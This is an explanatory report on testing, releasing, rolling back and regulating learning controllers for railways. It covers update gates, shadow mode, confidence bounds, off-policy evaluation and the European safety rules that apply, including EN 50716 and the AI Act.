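Operators are more likely to take over successfully if they are warned earlier. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed assistant for power grids that alerts operators in advance when it has low confidence in its next action. In a traffic controller, five minutes' warning would give the dispatcher in the example more than the three minutes needed to understand the situation. Such warnings only work for problems the learner can detect, and a learner that has gone wrong may assign high confidence to its mistakes.

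How people work with the system day to day also affects how well they can take over from it. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe two arrangements that railways are exploring. In one, AI reschedules trains by itself while supervisors review its performance and adjust its settings. In the other, dispatchers and AI watch the traffic and work out decisions together. The second should keep dispatchers better prepared to take over because they are already making decisions, though it saves less labour. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not measure how well either arrangement preserves skill.

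Railways can give dispatchers practice before such results are available. If each dispatcher ran the traffic without the learner for one shift in ten, they would get about 160 hours of practice a year. Choosing those shifts at random would also allow a fair comparison between the dispatchers and the learner. Trains might be slightly more delayed during those shifts, but the dispatchers would have recent experience of the work when the learner failed.

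## How is a learned update accepted, and how is it undone?

Engineers must decide which version of the learning controller may run the trains, both before it takes over again from a fallback and whenever it learns something new. An *update gate* is a fixed set of tests that each learned update must pass before it can affect a train. The controller can learn continuously, but its updates reach the trains only as separate, tested releases.

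### From a copy to the whole fleet

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends releasing a new version in six steps: tests on stored scenarios, stress tests in a simulator, replay in a digital twin (a detailed simulation of the real system), shadow mode, release to a small part of the system, and full release. In *shadow mode*, the new version calculates commands that the software records but does not carry out. The textbook allows full release only after engineers have tested monitoring and rollback.

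The table adapts this route to a metro with 100 trains that each make 300 stops a day. The times are illustrative.

| Stage | What happens | Time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | A copy of the controller learns from the fleet's data, away from the trains | 1 day | Actions the live controller never took |
| Regression tests | The copy drives a fixed set of simulated scenarios, including rare ones | 2 days | Conditions nobody put in the set |
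| Shadow mode | The copy runs on the trains without controlling them | 7 days | How the trains would have responded |
| Limited release | Five trains use the new version | 7 days | Rare faults |
| Wider release | 25 trains use it | 7 days | Very rare faults |
| Full release | All trains use it, with the previous version still loaded | – | Slow drift |

The copy needs its own software environment. Ghosh and colleagues, who ran learning algorithms in health trials, warn that a half-tested change can get into the live system if the development and live versions share program files.

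The controller on the trains is frozen between releases, so the gate turns online learning into periodic offline retraining, and the railway gives up most of the speed that made online learning attractive. Each version is 24 days out of date when it reaches the whole fleet. In the earlier example, brake wear adds 5 centimetres a day to the stopping distance, so trains already stop 1.2 metres past the mark by then. If a new version follows every week, the error grows to about 1.5 metres before the next one arrives. Updates learned in the first week of leaf fall reach the whole fleet in the fifth week, when the leaves may be nearly gone.

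Engineers can recover some of this speed by keeping last autumn's accepted version and switching to it when the leaves start to fall. They can also let the controller learn one parameter, such as the braking distance, on the train within a range they have already assessed, and send every other change through the gate.

### Testing against the version in service

A *regression* is a case that the old version handled and the new one does not. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026) lists the absence of regressions, alongside accuracy, among the things operators should monitor continuously. For the metro, the tests should include wet leaves, an overloaded train, a failed sensor, a speed restriction that starts halfway through braking, and a reconstruction of every past incident.

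Average scores can hide regressions. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two learned planners, which choose a self-driving car's path, offline on seven groups of real driving logs in sequence. They then compared the results with the original version, which represented the one in service. One planner, PlanTF, originally passed 32 of 56 simulated scenarios. After one set of updates, its average driving score had fallen by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was small enough to be chance. But it now failed 9 of the 32 scenarios it had originally passed, and passed only 5 that it had originally failed. A gate that checked only for a clear fall in the average would have accepted this version.

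A run of harmless updates is also weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. With one training method, the other planner scored 0.82 before any updates and averaged 0.79 over the first six, then fell to 0.32 after the seventh. When Li and colleagues trained it on the same seven groups in reverse order, it finished at 0.78. The same method and data can produce a good controller or a bad one, so engineers have to test each new version as well as approve the training method.

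The gate should compare each candidate with a fixed reference version as well as its immediate predecessor, because a railway that checks only against the predecessor can miss small losses that add up. A common measure of forgetting can also miss losses because it compares the final model's performance on each group with its performance just after learning that group. For PlanTF, this measure showed no detectable change because, on average, the damage was already present just after the planner learned each group.

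None of the update methods in the main experiments measurably improved on the original planner in simulated driving. This is a reason to keep the current version by default, although the result covers only two car planners and a small set of scenarios and does not show that updates usually fail.

### What shadow mode can and cannot show

Shadow mode exposes a new version to real sensors, timing and data gaps at little risk to the trains. It can reveal that the new version crashes, responds too slowly or issues absurd commands. But the trains always follow the live controller, so shadow mode can't show how the new version would handle the results of its own commands.

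Suppose the live controller starts braking 200 metres before the mark, from 20 metres per second, at 1 metre per second squared. The candidate has learned to wait until 150 metres, but by then the live controller has already slowed the train to 17.3 metres per second. From that speed, the candidate calculates the same deceleration as the live controller, and the two agree for the rest of the stop. The log contains less than three seconds of disagreement. If the candidate had been driving, the train would still have been travelling at 20 metres per second with 150 metres left. It would have needed a deceleration of 1.33 metres per second squared, and if the brakes could deliver only 1, it would have overrun the mark by 50 metres.

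The gap is wider on a network. If the candidate had sent a freight train through a junction first, later positions, delays and conflicts in the area would have been different, but the log contains only the traffic the live controller produced. A candidate whose individual decisions look sensible for a month could therefore still jam the area within an hour of taking over.

Li and colleagues measured how misleading this kind of evidence can be. In an open-loop test, they compared a planner's intended path with the path recorded in the log, much as shadow mode compares commands. In a closed-loop test, the planner drove a simulated car, so its actions affected the situations it faced next. The updated PlanTF scored better than the original in 6 of 12 runs on the open-loop test, but worse in all 12 on the closed-loop test. The open-loop test still ranked the PlanTF runs in much the same order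 as the closed-loop test and detected the other planner's collapses. It can therefore serve as a coarse screen, but passing it is not evidence that the candidate drives well.

Shadow mode can also catch faults that earlier tests miss. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried a staged upgrade process on a simulated robot that handles objects. They report that shadow mode revealed 40 per cent of the regressions that isolated tests had missed.

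Railway plans for shadow mode mostly concern obstacle detection, where its main weakness hardly applies. A camera's view of the track is the same whether or not the software's output reaches the brakes, so engineers can compare the detections with what was there. A good result in shadow mode is therefore much stronger evidence that a detector works than that a controller does.

### How large a trial does the gate need?

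The candidate eventually has to drive in a realistic simulator or on a few trains, and engineers have to decide whether its results are good enough. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, propose a strict rule. The software calculates a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance, a value that the true performance probably exceeds. It accepts the candidate only if this bound reaches a baseline, such as the current version's performance. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the current version stays in use.

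Suppose each stop earns a score of 1 minus the stopping error in metres, with 0 for errors of a metre or more. An average error of 20 centimetres gives a score of 0.80. Hoeffding's inequality states that for *n* independent results between 0 and 1, the chance that their average exceeds the true mean by ε or more is at most e^(−2*n*ε²). Setting this equal to an accepted risk δ and solving for *n* gives

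*n* = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²)

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. A margin of 0.05, or 5 centimetres, then requires 3/0.005, or about 600 trials.

| Margin ε | Independent trials | If each trial is a stop, with five trains | If each trial is a day of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 10 hours | 1.6 years |
| 0.02 | 3,700 | 2.5 days | 10 years |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 10 days | 41 years |

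The last column shows a problem for ordering trains at junctions, which is otherwise one of the better uses for online learning. One decision can affect traffic for hours, so two decisions on the same morning are not independent trials, and a whole day may be the smallest unit that engineers can score. A railway could not wait 41 years to confirm an improvement of one point in a hundred. It would have to rely on simulation, accept only large improvements, or combine results from areas that do not affect one another.

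Stops are not fully independent either. If a tenth of the variation in stopping error comes from something that lasts all day, such as the weather, 300 stops on one day provide only as much information as about 10 independent stops. One train would then need about 62 days to provide the equivalent of 600 independent trials. Running 62 trains on the same day would not help much, because they would share the same weather.

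The gate rejects about half of the candidates that are better by exactly the margin, because their measured average falls short of the required value. 600 trial stops are enough only if engineers already know the current version's score precisely. If they have to measure both versions in the same experiment, they need about 1,200 stops with each.

Hoeffding's inequality requires so much data because it assumes nothing about the results except their range. If stopping errors have a standard deviation of 8 centimetres, as in a typical log, a method based on the bell curve needs about 170 stops for a margin of 1 centimetre, instead of 15,000. Thomas and colleagues compared three bounds on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a program must rock an underpowered car back and forth to climb a hill. A bound similar in approach to Hoeffding's allowed a safe improvement after 900 complete runs,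 or 400 when the method limited how far the candidate could depart from the original policy. The least strict bound, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data, needed as few as 50. In all cases the method wrongly accepted a candidate less than 0.6 per cent of the time, well below the permitted 5 per cent. These error rates are encouraging, but the looser bounds rely on approximations that may fail when a few extreme results matter most.

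Even a sound bound on the average score does not show that an update is safe. If an update causes one 5-metre overrun in 10,000 stops, the average score falls by less than 0.0001. The gate therefore needs separate limits for dangerous events, and the safety filter must stay in place.

### Passing the gate again and again

Engineers must not test a candidate on the data it learned from, because it may fit chance patterns in that data. Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the data to find one candidate and save the rest for a single test. If engineers tested 20 candidates on the same data and kept any that passed, each would have a 5 per cent chance of passing wrongly, and at least one probably would.

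Repeated updates create the same problem over time. The 2015 paper put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy, over any number of updates, at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*, corrected this bound to *k*δ for *k* updates, up to a maximum of 1. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 updates, so a controller updated nightly would have no guarantee left in less than three weeks.

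To keep the total risk at 5 per cent over 365 updates, engineers can set δ to 0.05/365 for each update. A margin of 0.05 then requires about 1,800 trials instead of 600. The number of trials only triples, even though δ is 365 times smaller, because δ appears inside a logarithm. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of trials.

A more serious problem is that these calculations assume conditions stay the same. Thomas and colleagues state that their guarantees are only approximate if the process that produces the data changes, but railways want learning controllers because conditions change. If a candidate update passes a trial of 15,000 dry stops in September, the guarantee applies only to September's conditions. A longer trial gives a tighter bound, but its data may be less like the conditions in which trains will use the update. Simulator tests of rare conditions partly fill this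 gap, although they depend on how well the simulator represents those conditions.

### Estimating an update's effect from old logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would have performed from data collected under an old one. Unlike shadow mode, it uses real outcomes, taken from occasions when the live controller took the action the candidate would have taken.

Suppose a junction controller lets a freight train through first in 20 per cent of cases, chosen at random, and holds it in the rest. Letting it through causes one minute of delay and holding it causes two, so the average is 1.8 minutes. The candidate would let the freight train through in 80 per cent of cases. *Importance sampling* gives each logged case a weight equal to its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the live controller. Cases where the freight train went first count 0.8/0.2 =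 4 times, and the others count 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times. For 100 logged cases, the estimate is

(20 × 4 × 1 + 80 × 0.25 × 2)/100 = 1.2 minutes

Off-policy evaluation estimates the delay a candidate update would have caused, without running the candidate. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, puts a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance, which a gate can use to decide whether to accept the update.

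The method fails if the live controller always holds the freight train, because the log then contains no cases in which it chose the alternative, and so nothing to weight. Most railway controllers choose the same action every time in the same situation, so their logs lack these cases. Choosing randomly among safe options would supply them but would add some delay.

Sequences of decisions are harder to evaluate because the weights of the individual decisions multiply. If a day contains ten decisions like the one above, a day on which the freight train always went first would count about a million times, and such a day almost never occurs. By a common rule of thumb, engineers would need about 130,000 logged days to learn as much as they would from one day with the candidate in charge. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that the variance from such weights rules out the strictest bounds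 in robotics, where data are scarce.

Small updates are much easier to judge. If the candidate raises the share of freight trains that go first from 20 to 25 per cent, it takes about 1.2 logged days to match the evidence from one real day over ten decisions, but about 2,300 over 500 decisions. Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful for modest changes to a short series of decisions, such as the approach to one station, and least useful for a whole day's traffic.

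### Starting with a few trains

Some faults appear only in service, however good the tests are. Staged release limits how many trains these faults affect at once. If a monitor needs 10 stops per train to raise an alarm, a faulty update affects 1,000 stops before the alarm when released to all 100 trains, but only 50 when released to five.

A staged release protects less well against rare faults. Five trains make 10,500 stops in a week, so a fault that occurs once in 1,000 stops will almost certainly appear. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 stops has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing that week. If so, it will probably appear within days of full release, when the fleet makes 30,000 stops a day. Monitoring therefore has to be as close after the last stage as during the first.

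It is better to test the update on trains with old and new brakes, on open and underground track, and at busy and quiet hours. Engineers would learn little about the rest of the fleet from five new trains with fresh brakes on a straight, dry line. It also helps to pair similar trains and update only one of each pair, since both then run in the same weather.

An update to a traffic controller can't be tried on five trains first, because the controller manages all the trains in its area together. The railway can instead release the update at one junction, preferably a quiet one with spare track. Trains will then leave that junction earlier or later than before, so engineers also have to measure delays at the neighbouring junctions, since the update may reduce delay at one junction by moving it to another.

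### What a rollback has to restore

If an update goes wrong, the railway returns to an earlier accepted version. This means restoring the rest of that version's software along with its parameters, because the parameters depend on it.

The data pipeline, which prepares measurements for the controller, has to match the restored version. If the pipeline supplies train weight in kilograms for the new version but the old one expects tonnes, the restored controller will treat a 200-tonne train as weighing 200,000 tonnes. Ghosh and colleagues report that in MiWaves, one of the health trials, the algorithm had the wrong time of day at each decision. The developers corrected this during the trial and gave the program a new version number. Parameters learned before such a correction may not suit the corrected program, so a railway would have to store each set of parameters with its matching program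 version.

A rollback also has to restore the earlier configuration and thresholds. Suppose learning reduced the average stopping error from 20 to 15 centimetres, and engineers lowered the monitor's baseline to match. After a rollback, the average error returns to 20. If the baseline stays at 15, a monitor with typical settings would raise a false alarm on each train about every 24 stops, or more than a thousand a day across the fleet, at a time when staff most need to trust it.

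If the restored version will keep learning, engineers also have to restore the *optimiser state*, which in many training methods includes a running average of recent corrections. Each new step continues partly in the direction of that average. Suppose the last correction moved the braking point by 10 centimetres and each later step is nine tenths of the one before. If engineers restore the braking point but not the running average, these later steps add up to 90 centimetres in the wrong direction unless corrections for new errors offset them.

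Stored experience carries the greatest hidden risk. A learner that replays old examples to avoid forgetting may have saved thousands of stops from a week when the position sensor read 2 metres short. If those examples remain, the restored controller will learn the same fault again. It might replay the corrupted week most often if it favours the examples on which it performs worst, as the wheel-fault model by Risca and colleagues does, because good parameters would fit that week's data badly.

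Engineers also have to decide how far to roll back. If the sensor failed on the 12th and the alarm came on the 20th, every version trained on data from those eight days is suspect, including any that passed the acceptance checks. A railway that kept only the previous version might have no safe version to restore, so it needs to keep several earlier versions and a record of the data used to train each one.

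### What a rollback cannot restore

A rollback restores the old software but leaves the trains where the bad update put them. If the update sent 12 trains into an area with room for 10, the old version starts with a jam that it would never have created and that its tests may not have included. Someone may have to move trains manually before any controller can help. Engineers should therefore test each rollback from traffic that a bad update might leave behind, as well as from normal traffic.

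Existing delays keep spreading after the fault has gone. Deleting contaminated data from the controller's memory does not remove them from other systems. A timetable planner may have used the same week's running times, and a maintenance model may have learned from the same brake readings.

People and other controllers may have adapted to an update before it is rolled back. Suppose an update made trains leave one junction 40 seconds late, and the controller at the next junction learned to allow for the delay. After the rollback, trains arrive 40 seconds earlier than that controller predicts. It may need several trains to adjust, and if its neighbours are also learning, the disturbance can spread along the line. Dispatchers who have learned to allow extra time at that junction will keep doing so until someone tells them about the change.

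Rolling back all the connected controllers together may still leave them in a combination of versions that the railway has never run. If three junctions each have five stored versions, there are 125 combinations, and the railway has probably run only a few of them. Engineers could store versions as tested sets and restore a whole set, but if only one controller is faulty, the two healthy ones also lose what they have learned.

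The old version may no longer suit current conditions, for example if the timetable has changed since it last ran. The railway should regularly retest stored versions with the current regression tests and withdraw any that fail. If none passes, it needs to use the conventional controller.

### What railways have tried

The most complete published process for rail comes from the safe.trAIn project and covers only offline retraining. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* reports that railways normally update safety software only every several months or years because reassessment takes long. According to the paper, learned models will probably need more frequent changes, for example after an anomaly in service, a change in surroundings or a new legal requirement for tests.

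In this process, engineers test the model alone, then with the rest of the software in simulation, then on the real hardware with physical sensors. Field tests on track follow, first in shadow mode and then in an "operative mode" in which the software controls the train. An independent assessor reviews the safety case before release. During operation, the system is monitored for unfamiliar conditions, and data is sent back for the next version. The process does not include a first release to only part of a fleet, perhaps because the project dealt with a single example train.

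The paper leaves open how to reuse earlier results when an assessor examines a changed system. The answer largely determines the speed of the whole process, because if every update restarts the assessment, automating the other steps saves little. (Whether an update needs fresh approval also depends on safety rules.)

Later work automated part of the process. *Continuous Development and Safety Assurance Pipeline for ML-Based Systems* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2024) presents the pipeline, and *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports the project's results. The pipeline uses Git to track versions of files and automatically produces much of the evidence for the safety case. But experts still have to judge some results, such as three-dimensional charts of data quality, and other evidence consists of reviews and documents. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues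 want software that can continuously assess an AI system in service without human intervention. The safe.trAIn results suggest that, at least for checks before release, people will remain involved for some time, which rules out nightly safety-related releases.

Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project found no sufficient way to show that the detector was reliable in rare cases, or that test results on synthetic images carried over to real ones. Methods for detecting data drift exist, but the project did not apply them to its train. These gaps affect the gate directly, because rare cases are the most important ones for regression tests to cover, and synthetic data are often the only source of them.

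Neither of these safe.trAIn papers reports a rollback trial, and there appear to be no published measurements of rollback on any railway. The closest measurements come from the robot simulation by Qin and colleagues. Before activating an upgrade, their software checks whether the rest of the system can still call the new version, whether existing safety policies still constrain it, whether its behaviour has changed in unsafe ways, and whether rollback and fallback would still work. The last check is easy to forget because an upgrade that works perfectly can still make it impossible to return to the previous version.

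The experiment consisted of 15 runs of six upgrade rounds each. When the software installed every upgrade without checks, 60 per cent of activations were unsafe by the final round. With the staged process, no activations were unsafe, and the robot completed 67.4 per cent of its tasks, compared with 72.9 per cent without checks. That reduction is modest, but even with no unsafe activations in 90 rounds, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent per round.

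When behaviour drifted after activation, rollback succeeded in 79.8 per cent of cases. This result comes from a simulated robot, so it is a poor guide to the exact rate for a train, but one failure in five is too frequent to ignore. A railway that lets a controller learn should therefore rehearse rollbacks on its own trains and record how long each takes and whether the restored version drives as it did before. Until it has those records, it should plan for rollback to fail and keep a conventional controller ready.

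## What do safety rules allow?

A railway still needs permission to use a learned update, even after testing it and rehearsing its rollback. European railway rules do not forbid online learning, but they call for someone to analyse and authorise each change to safety software before it takes effect. A controller that changes itself 300 times a day cannot comply unless engineers have agreed the changes in advance or shown that the changes cannot affect safety.

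### What "not recommended" means for railway software

The main European standard for software in signalling and on trains is EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023), issued by the electrotechnical standards committee CENELEC. It rates techniques for designing software architecture at each safety integrity level (SIL). AI and machine learning are rated together. They are "not recommended" at SIL 1 through 4, and there is no recommendation for or against them at Basic Integrity, the class below SIL 1.

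This is not a prohibition, although some summaries call it one. The standard uses five marks, none of which forbids a technique: mandatory, highly recommended, recommended, no recommendation and not recommended. A developer who uses a technique marked "not recommended" has to explain why in the project's quality assurance plan or in a document that the plan refers to.

The mark does make approval harder. The standard lists approved combinations of techniques for each SIL. The assessor must accept any of these and checks only that the developer has applied it correctly. If the developer justifies a different set, the assessor "may find this acceptable", and so may also refuse. A developer who wants to use machine learning at SIL 2 therefore has to convince the assessor that the choice of techniques is justified, which developers who use an approved combination don't have to do.

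What safety rules allow a learning controller to do depends largely on how the railway has classified the function. Under Foreste and Viacava's ratings, EN 50716 would require a special rationale for a learner that sets the braking effort, but not for one that can only shift the stopping point.

The same list covers several of the measures that designers might put around a learner.

| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
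|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Safety bag (an independent monitor that permits only safe actions) | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended |
| Fault detection and diagnosis | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Graceful degradation (keeping the essential functions after a fault) | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
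| Diverse programming (separate programs for one task) | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Backward recovery (resetting to an earlier state after a fault) | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

The standard therefore favours safety filters, monitors and simpler fallbacks, but it gives backward recovery the same rating as AI. In backward recovery, the software returns to an internal state shown to be consistent, then has to compensate for whatever has happened since. An automatic rollback on a moving train would work in much the same way, and its designers should expect to write a rationale for it. A rollback by engineers in the depot is an ordinary change of software version.

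A separate annex explains the caution about AI. Engineers normally break the requirements for a system down into requirements for each software component and check every step. They cannot do this with a trained model, because its behaviour comes from data. CENELEC names four problems that it is not confident anyone can solve with existing techniques or those now in development:

- The training data must cover enough cases to make an unrepresented situation sufficiently unlikely.
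- Engineers cannot analyse the structure of the trained software, so they do not know how much of it their tests have covered.
- The model's main advantage is that it handles situations nobody specified, which makes it hard to check that it has learned the right function.
- The model learns correlations and not causes, so a tiny change in its input can completely change its output.

These problems are much smaller for a stopping controller that learns one braking distance than for a neural network. Engineers can read the controller's formula and test the whole range of braking distances, so they have a reasonable chance of writing a convincing rationale. Online learning makes the first problem worse for any model, because the training data are still growing when the assessor signs the report.

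### Authorisation before every change

The standard's rules on changing software are a bigger obstacle than the mark against AI. For each change, engineers must analyse the impact and state what they need to verify, validate and assess again. Someone must then authorise the change before it is implemented. Engineers then return to the appropriate phase of development and repeat all the later phases. If there are several changes, they must consider the combined effect, which may require a complete retest. A metro with 100 trains that each learn at 300 stops a day would make 30,000 changes a day.

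A learned number could be treated as a variable rather than as part of the software, so that new values would not need authorisation. Train software already updates its estimates of speed and weight constantly, and nobody authorises each value. This argument is reasonable if engineers have verified the program for every value the variable can take. It is much weaker for a neural network, because its thousands of parameters determine what the program does. Treating them as variables would avoid the rule on authorising software changes without meeting its purpose.

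Certification also depends on where the training takes place. If a learned function has a SIL, the standard applies to the training algorithm as well as the model. When the algorithm runs in an office, it can plausibly count as a support tool. Developers then need evidence that its output is correct or that later checks will detect errors, and an update gate could supply that evidence. When the algorithm runs on the train, it is operational software and has to meet the SIL of the function it serves. Moving from offline retraining to online learning therefore adds certification work even if the algorithm stays the same.

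### The 2026 draft amendment

A coming amendment will not relax these rules. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft from April 2026, adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. According to EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body, the amendment responds to misunderstandings about the AI provisions. CENELEC cannot yet make those provisions less restrictive, according to the notice, because there are still no mature, widely accepted standards for verifying AI in safety-critical railway systems.

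In the draft text, which appears on iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* page, the marks apply to software that runs in service, not directly to support tools or the production of source code. An engineer could therefore use AI to draft test cases for a SIL 4 system without falling under the "not recommended" mark, although the separate rules for tools would still apply. Under the draft, developers should also record the versions of any models and data that keep changing inside a cloud-based tool. The draft omits the 2023 edition's remark that industry had so far used AI components only where rigorous software verification was unnecessary.

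CENELEC set its members a deadline of 26 June 2026. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, records that its own voting closed on 5 June. iTeh Standards lists the amendment as unpublished, with an expected date of 25 April 2027. Until CENELEC publishes the amendment, the 2023 text applies without it.

### Is a nightly update a significant change?

EN 50716 covers how engineers change software. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), amended in 2015, sets out how a railway decides whether a change of any kind is safe enough. The *proposer* is responsible for this decision and may be a train operator, an infrastructure manager, a maintenance company or a manufacturer.

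Suppose a train operator wants to introduce a controller that updates every night. The operator first asks whether the change affects safety. If it does not, the operator can skip the rest of the method. If it does, the operator decides whether the change is *significant*, using expert judgement and six criteria unless a national rule settles the question. The entries for the two controllers below are plausible judgements and do not come from the regulation.

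| Criterion | Braking distance that can move by half a metre | Neural network that sets braking effort on a driverless train |
|---|---|---|
| Worst credible consequence, allowing for outside barriers | Doors out of line with the platform | Injuries or deaths if the barriers are weak |
| Novelty | Learning is new, but the formula is simple | High |
| Complexity | Low | High |
| Inability to monitor and intervene | Low, since each stop reveals the error | High for rare failures |
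| Inability to go back | Low, since engineers restore one number | Higher, since program, data and memory must match |
| Effect together with other recent changes | Limited by the fixed range | Can grow from night to night |

If the operator decides that the change is not significant, it only has to keep documents that justify the decision. This might seem to let the operator classify every nightly update as not significant and file a short note for each.

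The last criterion rules this out because the operator has to take into account all recent safety-related changes to the same system that it judged insignificant. In the earlier buffer-stop example, nightly shifts that each looked trivial added up to a serious risk within ten nights.

### Three ways to show that the risk is acceptable

For a significant change, the operator defines the system, identifies the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable. The operator can show this by following a code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly.

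Deutsche Bahn tried all three for a system that inspects trains but does not control them. A robot photographs the underside of high-speed trains, and a learned model is meant to look for defects. Walter and Hegemann (2024), in *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*, report that existing rulebooks covered only part of the problem. They knew of no comparable system with a long service record, so they had to estimate the risk explicitly and write their own safety requirements.

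A learning controller would probably face the same difficulty. A code of practice must be widely recognised on railways, or the operator must justify it to the assessor. The obvious candidate, EN 50716, recommends against machine learning at every SIL.

Comparison with a reference system looks more promising, because last night's version of the controller resembles tonight's. But the regulation requires a reference system to have proved acceptably safe in use, and one night of service is very little evidence of that. A frozen version with years of service would be a better reference. The operator would then have to show that the learner is at least as safe wherever it differs from the frozen version, which is what an update gate checks.

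Walter and Hegemann ran into a problem with such comparisons when they planned a trial in which the robot and a human worker inspect the same trains. They could not settle whether a defect that only the robot finds should always make up for one that only the worker finds, or only if the two defects are equally dangerous. A learned update raises the same question if it prevents a hundred small overruns and causes one large one. It would be safer not to allow trade-offs between minor and severe failures.

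Explicit estimation has numerical targets for technical systems, and Foreste and Viacava started from these. The strictest target, 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, applies to failures that could lead directly to many deaths.

Besides meeting the numerical target, the European Commission requires developers to control design faults through processes set out in commonly acknowledged standards, such as EN 50716. Small changes in the assumptions must also not lead to very different safety requirements. The controller in the buffer-stop example would have difficulty meeting this last requirement unless a fixed limit kept its shifts small.

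The regulation allows a less demanding target when a failure cannot cause the accident by itself and *barriers* outside the system keep the overall level of safety the same. A safety filter could be such a barrier, which gives designers a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the filter separate from the learner.

### Who assesses the change?

An independent assessment body then examines how the operator applied the method and what results it got. This body can be part of the operator's organisation if it meets the independence and competence requirements. It writes a report for the operator. The operator decides how to act on the report but must justify any disagreement in writing. Finally, the operator signs a declaration that it has controlled all identified hazards to an acceptable level. Some changes also need a new authorisation from the national safety authority.

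No assessor could do this every night, but the operator can define the change as the introduction of learning and ask the assessor to examine the learning rule, the permitted range, the monitor, the filter and the fallback together. Updates within that range would then count as normal operation of an accepted system, while any update outside it would be a new change. The regulation was not written with learning systems in mind, so the operator would have to persuade its assessor that this reading is right.

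Acceptance on one railway may not carry over to another. Assessors elsewhere are bound by an existing safety assessment report only if the system will work under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions. A controller that learned on a dry, level line would need further assessment before it was used on a steep one with trees beside the track.

The regulation does not cover some railways. EU countries could exclude metros and trams from the safety directive it is based on, and national rules apply to those they excluded. These exclusions matter because a stopping controller that learns would be most useful on metros.

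### How far does the EU AI Act reach?

The AI Act deals with online learning more directly than the railway rules do. Its definition of AI includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Three of the Act's articles on high-risk systems are relevant here.

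Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of systems that continue to learn in service to remove or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The junction controller that always holds the freight train has a feedback loop of this kind. The article also allows developers to achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but it does not require such plans in every case.

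Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. Changes that the developer determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as one, even if the system makes them by learning. If the developer documents that the braking distance may change by up to 50 centimetres, with evidence for the whole range, a change of 30 centimetres needs no new assessment. A change of 80 centimetres would need one if it affected compliance with the Act.

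Article 72 requires developers to monitor their systems after sale. The purpose, according to the definition in Osborne Clarke's copy, is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. A performance monitor could supply much of the data, but the railway usually holds the logs, so it and the developer would have to agree on access before the system enters service.

### Why railways are mostly outside it

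Most of the Act does not apply directly to trains and signalling. Annex I lists product laws in two sections, and the rail interoperability directive is in Section B. Under Article 2(2), only a few articles apply to high-risk AI in products covered by Section B. These are the articles on classification and on changes to other laws, plus a few others, such as the new Article 60a. Articles 15, 43(4) and 72 are not among them.

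One of the articles that do apply amends the rail directive. It requires the Commission to take into account the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems when it writes rail rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 15 but not Articles 43(4) or 72. Article 15's duty to deal with feedback loops may therefore reach railways through later technical specifications, but Article 43(4)'s exemption for planned changes will not reach them that way. A railway can cite Article 43(4) as a model for its own approval but cannot rely on it for permission to make such changes.

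Annex III lists high-risk uses separately. In the 2024 text, its entry on critical infrastructure includes critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not name railways or air traffic. A learning controller that serves as a safety component of a power grid would therefore have to meet all three articles. Those articles would probably not apply directly to a controller that decides the order of trains at a junction. They may not apply to metros at all, because the rail interoperability directive does not cover metros either.

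The amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also changed what counts as a *safety component*. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The preamble excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation.

The definition also covers any component whose failure endangers health and safety, whatever its purpose. A learning controller meant to save energy could therefore be covered if, for example, it can overheat the brakes on a long descent. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission has drafted guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. These may help with borderline cases.

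The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months for the products in Annex I, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Power grids have to prepare for the first date, but neither date matters much for railways.

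### Aviation and cross-sector guidance

Aviation regulators have been more explicit about learning in service. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning. It gives guidance for systems that assist people or work in a team with them, provided that developers train the model offline and freeze it before approval. Online learning is outside its scope, so the guidance would not have covered NASA's NF-15B.

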